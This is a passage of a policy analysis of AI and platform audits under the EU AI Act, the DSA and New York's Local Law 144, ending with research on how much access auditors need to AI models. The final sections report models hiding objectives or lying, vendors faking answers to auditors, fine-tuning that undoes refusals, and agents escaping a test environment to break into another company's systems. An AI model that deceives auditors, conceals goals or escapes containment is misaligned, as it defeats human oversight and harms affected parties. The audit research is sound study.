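That citation creates the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard need not separately prove that it meets the matching legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that complies in another way has to prove that it meets the requirement.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The standard changes less for the CV vendor than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in announcing that it "changes everything". The vendor can use it to show that its procedures are in order, but a management standard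 for every sector cannot specify how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates is acceptable.

Standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity are meant to follow. The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment.

If standards are late, the CV vendor has to work out its own criteria but can still use internal control. The delay matters more for a provider of biometric systems, which must go to a notified body until standards or common specifications cover all the requirements. Late standards therefore also create more work for notified bodies.

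CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes the comment stage, with the comments left for the next version. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

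A committee that decides how much bias a hiring tool may show is making a political choice as well as a technical one. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint about the openness of this work and the range of experts on JTC 21. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

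### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers, including their auditors' competence and how they plan audits.

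An accreditation body can thus check a certifier against 42006, and the certifier can check the CV vendor against 42001, without anyone testing whether the CV tool treats women fairly. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. 42001 leaves an organisation considerable freedom to set its own objectives and decide which risks to accept, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to other people.

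The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and a certifier that meets 42006 is not a notified body unless an EU member state has designated it as one. The certificate may still save work. *BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, explains that companies with a 42001 system can use a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations. The vendor could reuse many of its procedures but would have to fill the gaps.

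### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the preamble are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, but the final text sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

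Systems already on sale are also exempt while their design stays largely the same. If the vendor lawfully sells its CV tool for the first time on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without ever assessing it under the Act. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most AI vendors update their products often enough to lose the exemption fairly soon. Until then, they have a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

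Smaller firms get lighter paperwork. The Omnibus distinguishes small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, from small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. To qualify for either category, firms must also stay within financial limits.

| | Before the Omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management system | Microenterprises (fewer than 10 staff) | All SMEs without partner or linked companies |
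| Lower ceiling on fines | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |

Notified bodies must accept the simplified form. Fines for most breaches are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A vendor with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

The simplified procedures are not supposed to lower the level of protection. How much they save will depend on a form and guidelines that the Commission has to write. Staff numbers are a poor guide to risk in this field, because a company with 30 employees can sell a CV tool that processes millions of applications.

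The Omnibus also lets a body apply once to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. It lets bodies already working under a product law assess AI in those products if their independence and competence have been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, by late January 2028. That is about six months before the AI duties for products begin, so the concession mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment.

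A designation covers only specified products and technologies. The new Annex XIV has separate codes for AI that processes structured data, images or text, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as agents. This should stop a body that knows only image software from certifying an AI agent. It could also leave a provider with an unusual combination, such as a biometric system built on a generative model, with few bodies to choose from.

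The assessment of AI in products now explicitly includes the manufacturer's quality management system. Machinery now falls almost entirely under its own law instead of the AI Act, and the Commission must adopt matching AI requirements that apply under that law by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not have to prove the same thing twice.

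A smaller change weakens public scrutiny. Providers that exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk rules no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. They still have to register the system, although the Commission had proposed abolishing this duty. Outsiders can see which exemption a provider relied on, but only authorities can obtain its reasoning.

### The dispute over self-assessment

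Critics object that the Act lets companies assess their own systems. The vendor of the CV tool, for example, chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the tool has passed, and it earns nothing if the tool fails. In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, the EU's data protection authorities called for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule.

When the Commission proposed the Act, it argued that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards were a reasonable solution while expertise in auditing AI was still developing. This argument depends on market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale. National authorities can demand a system's documentation and training data, and can obtain its source code if those and further testing prove insufficient. They can also fine a provider, order it to correct or withdraw a system,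 and challenge its claim that a system is not high-risk.

The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It also gave the office these powers over systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include product-related systems. The office can inspect premises in the EU and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and the provider pays it.

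Internal control makes these powers more useful, because an investigator starts with a signed declaration and a file of test reports. A vendor that has left out a failed test has created evidence against itself. But this helps only if authorities inspect the files, and the preamble to the Omnibus notes that member states were slow to set up their authorities. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but that applies only to the parts of the Act already in force. Authorities will have to look for biased hiring tools themselves, since complaints won't help much when each rejected applicant sees only one rejection and not the pattern.

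Liability is a weaker safeguard than defenders suggest, at least for the CV tool. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job opportunity. A rejected applicant could sue under discrimination law, but would usually be suing the employer rather than the vendor. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A damages claim is a more serious threat to the maker of tumour-detection software, but a notified body already has to assess that product.

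The defenders' best argument is the shortage of notified bodies, and the MDR supplies the numbers. The EU adopted the MDR in 2017 and required notified bodies to qualify again under stricter rules. By January 2023, when the Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time, only 36 had done so. Its proposal reported the position in October 2022:

| Medical device certificates | Number |
|---|---|
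| Applications under the new law | 8,120 |
| Certificates issued under the new law | 1,990 |
| Old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024 | about 21,400 |
| Total new certificates that notified bodies expected to have issued by May 2024 | about 7,000 |

A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months to obtain. Old and new certificates do not correspond one to one, but the gap was still far too large to close in time, and hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Notified bodies were only part of the problem, because many manufacturers were not ready either.

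These figures allow a rough estimate of how long compulsory third-party assessment would take for AI. The forecast implied that 36 bodies would issue about 5,000 more certificates in 19 months, or about seven per body each month. Ten AI bodies working at that pace would issue fewer than 900 certificates a year. If 5,000 hiring, credit and education systems needed certificates, certifying them all would take more than five years, and some certificates would expire before the last were issued. The number of systems is a guess, and an AI assessment could be quicker or slower than a medical one. Even so, requiring a notified body for every Annex III system in December 2027 would probably have led to another postponement.

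The shortage of notified bodies is a reason to phase in third-party assessment rather than rule it out. The number of notified bodies under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) had grown to about 50 by 2025 because manufacturers had to use them. Under the AI Act, few companies outside biometrics and regulated products will need a notified body, so few firms have a reason to train assessors. Capacity may therefore take a long time to appear unless the EU first creates demand for it. Assessment by a notified body does not guarantee compliance, however, as the breast implant scandal that preceded the MDR showed.

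Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Hiring would be a sensible place to start, because people harmed by hiring tools are so unlikely to find out. To make that case, the Commission would need to know how often self-assessed tools break the rules. Vendors don't have to submit their test results, so market surveillance authorities would have to test a sample of tools themselves.

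## What the first compulsory algorithm audits found

No provider has yet had to assess a system under the AI Act, but two other laws have required outside audits of automated systems for long enough to judge the results. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, in July 2023, but few employers there have published an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of the largest online platforms and search engines, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. Nearly all the platforms have published one, and most received a negative overall opinion, but auditors often gave no conclusion on duties that the regulator was already investigating.

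### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The duty to have a CV-screening tool audited falls on the employer that buys it, not the vendor that made it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) says this is partly because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. As a result, the employer and its auditor usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the model works.

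The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the ranking. Men and women might be equally likely to score above the median while very few women reach the top 5%, and an employer with many applicants may interview only that 5%. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

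Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The employer violates Local Law 144 only if it skips the audit, doesn't publish the results or doesn't give notice. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The search for audit reports

Wright and colleagues tested how much of this a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, a random sample drawn mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and gave employers a chance to correct it.

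| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study does not show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report or notice might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might have emailed its notices to applicants, or posted its report where the students didn't find it. On the other hand, it might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and not published the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer has complied.

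Much of the uncertainty comes from the legal definition. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two employers could therefore buy the same CV tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its use is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

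The published results looked good. Only 13 of the 18 reports were different, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. Of the 386 impact ratios in those 13 reports, only nine were below 0.80. Even a fair tool will produce some low ratios among small groups by chance, so it is surprising to find so few unless the auditors had very large samples.

Selective publication is a likely explanation. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Before the student search began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. Withholding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit that used the published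 ratios as evidence could cost much more.

The reports also omitted about a fifth of the ratios, for groups that each made up less than 2% of the data. City rules allow these omissions to avoid misleading figures from tiny samples. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and takes complaints from the public, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

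In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same 32 companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

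These were only possible breaches, and the Comptroller's staff also had to judge which employers the law covered. But both teams used the same definition, so most of the 17-fold difference in the number of possible breaches they found must come from how carefully they looked.

In the department's defence, it had no legal power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand documents, according to Wright and colleagues, so it depended on complaints and on what employers chose to reveal. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. More careful checks should catch employers that admit to using a covered tool and then publish nothing, but will do less about employers that say their tool is not covered.

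New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. If the report counts how many employers use them, it will supply the figure that Wright and colleagues lacked. In Illinois, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require notice and prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike Local Law 144, the Illinois rules therefore make discrimination itself a breach.

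One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144, though it still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software and nobody has to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

### How the Digital Services Act audits work

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Designated services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also explain how their recommender systems choose which posts or videos a user sees. Other rules cover advertising, complaints and reports of illegal content. Article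 37 requires a yearly audit of whether the company meets all these duties and any commitments it has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and publishes the report.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* lists the possible opinions as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the measures or why it refuses, and must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit. An auditor that cannot reach an opinion on something must explain why.

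A 2024 European Union delegated regulation adds rules on audit methods. Auditors need relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence and representative samples. Their analysis of compliance must cover algorithmic systems, but they have to test those systems only if they still have "reasonable doubts". Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, observes that the regulation does not say how large a sample should be or what counts as a material error in a company's transparency report. Two competent auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different conclusions about the same platform.

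The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing AI.

### The results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count, covering the second round of audits and comparing it with the first. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it was one of the auditors, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

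| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

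Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round instead of 16, apparently because it includes the two with no overall opinion.

The overall opinions are a poor guide to how well a platform behaves. One breach is enough for a negative opinion, so a platform that leaves some figures out of a transparency report can get the same opinion as one that fails to protect children. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, and they seem to show that platforms improved. But KPMG's three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on a duty one year and reaches no conclusion on it the next, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

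Similar caution applies to rankings of platforms. In KPMG's comparison, the pornography site Stripchat ranked best in the second round, while Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. The reports for both platforms gave one conclusion for a whole article of the DSA, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. This multiplied Wikipedia's negative conclusions and Stripchat's positive ones.

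Zornetta studied the first 19 audit reports and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. In the second round, platforms did worst on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of the reports that covered it, up from 15% the year before. An auditor can check a duty like this by sampling cases and looking for the required message.

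Auditors were less decisive about systemic risks. In the second round, their conclusions on the duty to identify and assess these risks were positive in 32% of cases, positive with comments in 45% and negative in 5%. They reached no conclusion in the other 18%.

### Where the auditors stopped

Many of the missing conclusions concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY left 14 provisions out of its first audit of Facebook for this reason, and KPMG left six out of its audit of TikTok. The accountants' industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also want to avoid the legal or professional trouble they could face if the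 Commission later reached a different conclusion.

The argument about evidence is weak. All auditors work with incomplete evidence, and they could give a conclusion and warn that an investigation was open. Holznagel also finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows an auditor to skip assessing a duty because the regulator is investigating it. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle.

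Where auditors did reach conclusions, they often judged companies by the companies' own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't define "frequently". Facebook's suspensions began at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. EY's agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred EY from interpreting the law and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. That is natural for an accounting firm, which is not hired to give legal advice, but it means the audit shows only that Facebook followed its own reading of the law. A more lenient reading would have made the audit easier to pass.

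The first audits gave algorithms little scrutiny. In its report on YouTube, EY disclaimed "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar disclaimers. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation, and confirmed that the main factors in the platform's recommendations matched the public description. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations lead children to harmful videos. Holznagel argues that years of research and press reports about such risks should have given any auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make testing compulsory.

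The rules encouraged this caution. The delegated regulation requires auditors to check whether a company's measures against risk are effective, but most of its detail concerns how the company assessed its risks. There was also no settled benchmark for an acceptable level of risk to, say, civic debate, so an auditor who failed a platform in the first year would have had to invent one.

### X and its two auditors

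The first audit of X shows that an auditor could do more. FTI reached conclusions on X's handling of systemic risk even though the Commission was already investigating it. It gave X negative conclusions on two of the main risk duties, and was the only auditor in the first round to give any. Among other gaps, X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment.

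X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Possible disagreement from the Commission is a fair reason to delay an expensive change, but a poor reason for failing to produce a document. X then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO's report contains no negative conclusion on any single duty, though its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

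Even FTI, the toughest auditor of the first round, seems to have wrongly passed X on outside researchers' access to data. Zornetta notes that FTI judged from X's internal processes that X was giving the access the DSA requires. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for transparency breaches that included obstructing this access. A few trial applications for data might have revealed the problem.

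### The third round

Some of the third-round reports were still unpublished at the start of December 2026, so no full count exists. This round's audits also cover the DSA's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors have a firmer standard for child safety too, because the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their own practices with those guidelines.

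Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would endanger adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The audit identified the problem, but Pornhub has kept its policy, and only the Commission can force it to change.

### Audit, definition or enforcement

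| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers that judge their own use of a tool to be covered | Services that the Commission names |
| What the company can decide | Whether the law applies to it | What vague legal terms mean, and which auditor to hire |
| Evidence | Impact ratios from hiring data | Mainly company documents and samples of decisions, with little testing of algorithms |
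| After a bad result | Nothing under this law | The company must act on the recommendations or justify refusing, and the Commission can investigate |

New York's main failure is in how the law defines the software it covers. Better auditors would have made little difference to the hundreds of employers that published nothing. Wright and colleagues propose covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and requiring employers to file their reports in one place. Because the EU has a clear list of designated services, KPMG could identify Temu and the pornography site XNXX as having published no second-round report by December 2025, but nobody can draw up a similar list for New York.

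New York's second failure was enforcement, as the department missed a lot at the companies it checked. The audit is narrow, but its impact ratio measures a tool's results, which most DSA audits don't do for recommender systems.

In the EU, the audits themselves are more to blame. FTI reached conclusions where other firms working under the same law did not, so the law did not force those firms to hold back, though vague duties and a permissive delegated regulation made it easy. The Commission shares responsibility because by the end of 2025 it had not formally said whether auditors may skip duties under investigation. Its defence, in the preamble to the delegated regulation, is that audits are only one of several sources of information for regulators. The record partly supports this. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations.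 KPMG traces the investigations to companies' answers to those requests, not to audit findings. But if the Commission can manage without audits of the most important duties, it is hard to see why companies should have to pay for those audits.

The audits will soon cover a general-purpose AI system. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to commission a yearly audit of it. If the auditor again gives no assurance on algorithms, it will have little to say about the main risks of a chatbot, because an algorithm produces the chatbot's answers.

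## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

New York's auditors usually could not see inside the hiring tools they tested, and most DSA auditors relied heavily on company documents. Deeper access would have helped with only some questions. An auditor measuring bias in a CV-screening tool gains more from testing it on more job applications than from seeing inside the model. But an auditor who suspects the vendor of falsifying the tool's answers may find no evidence without looking inside. Access also puts the company's secrets at risk, so how much an auditor gets should depend on the legal question the audit must answer.

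### What each kind of access allows

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, which are numbers learned in training, to turn what it receives into new numbers called activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of this process an auditor can see and use.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
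|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Measure failure rates and gaps between groups, and search for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Search for failures with better clues |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy its weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
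| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study the model's internal workings and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Check procedures and trace problems to their source |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four. An auditor with every training record but no way to query the model can review how the company built it, but cannot test it.

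Companies have good reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and training records may contain trade secrets or personal data. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data, work out hidden features of a model or train a cheaper imitation.

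### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a limited number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule failures out. Even a long series of queries without a failure is weak evidence against one that only a single unusual phrase would trigger.

With white-box access, an auditor can search for such phrases much more efficiently, by calculating how each small change to an input would change the output and following the changes that lead towards a failure. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on openly available models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Black-box auditors can use the same method, but it works only if the two models share a weakness.

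Retraining a model can reveal abilities that ordinary queries miss. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may leave the dangerous knowledge in place, and further training on a few harmful examples can make the model comply again. This matters most when outsiders can retrain the model, because the developer has released the weights, the developer sells retraining as a service, or someone has stolen the weights.

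An auditor with only black-box access also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the company could switch off. Outside-the-box information helps with this, and can also show where to look for bias, for example when the people whose judgements were used to train the model were unrepresentative.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on what black-box access can do. It treats this access as the minimum for a useful audit, because querying a system gives concrete evidence about it, works for any type of model and exposes less than deeper access would. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough, but neither establishes how much an auditor gains from each extra level of access.

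Anthropic's 2025 auditing game came closer to a direct test. Teams with different access searched a language model for a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the result comes from one model and a handful of teams. The successful team also had both the weights (white-box access) and the training data (outside-the-box access), so the comparison doesn't show whether one or the other made the difference.

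### Varying access, data and computing power together

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published experiments that separated the effects of these resources. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit task from the information the access level allowed. They varied the access level, the amount of data from the audited model and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

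The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive answer. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The small effect of access is expected, because a fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

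The second task was to detect manipulated answers. The researchers trained 1,500 small models and imagined a developer who, when asked about one input, secretly reports the model's response to another. For example, a vendor could return a similar man's score whenever the auditor submits a woman's CV. The substitute was always a plausible-looking input that reversed the model's answer.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.00.

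Probes that used only the model's outputs scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the model's raw score, which shows how strongly it favours an answer, raised the average by 0.08. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The final average was only about 0.69, though this includes probes that had very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

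In this experiment, the developer handed over real activations from the wrong input. A developer more determined to cheat could also fabricate the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered factual questions, sometimes after being told to lie, and the probe had to identify the lies without access to those instructions.

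With 3,000 transcripts but without activations from any hidden layer (the layers between input and output), the average AUROC was 0.90. It was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and activations from the hidden layer nearest the output, so adding that layer helped more than using thirty times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts a probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035. A company that refuses to hand over its weights might still agree to share one layer's activations, and the auditor would lose little on this task.

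Full access helped more with Mistral than with Google's Gemma. Using only the text of the reply, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule that set the right level of access for auditing Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. Even with the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses an answer it would not normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. They may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

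AUROC is not the share of lies that a detector catches, which depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. If the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the conversion is:

| AUROC | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.92 | 63% |
| 0.98 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

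Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 replies are lies, and that a detector is set to wrongly flag 5% of the honest replies, which is 495. It would catch 15 of the lies if its AUROC were 0.67, and 95 if its AUROC were 0.99. An auditor could use the better detector to choose replies for closer examination, but a regulator could not fine anyone based on a flag alone.

These experiments don't refute Casper and colleagues. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, far fewer than a real hiring tool would. None of the tasks tested retraining or access to training data, which Casper and colleagues claim are among the main advantages of deeper access. A better method might also get more from the same access than these probes did. But the researchers trained their probes on known lies, and a real auditor may have few of those. The safest conclusion is that the value of access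 depends heavily on the task, and that deeper access does not by itself make a detector reliable on new problems.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

A company can let auditors examine a model's internals on its own computers at its offices, so they don't need to take a copy. Casper and colleagues compare this to the on-site inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors. Confidentiality agreements can restrict what auditors disclose, as they do for employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, since rival AI companies regularly try to recruit them.

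Being on site does not guarantee good access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers from the non-profit evaluator METR carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A remote auditor without these limits might have learned more.

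For remote work, the company can offer de facto white-box access through a software interface. The auditor might develop an analysis on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. Even so, some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a way to settle disputes when a company objects to a particular request. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects secrets, but the auditor has to trust the system that wrote it.

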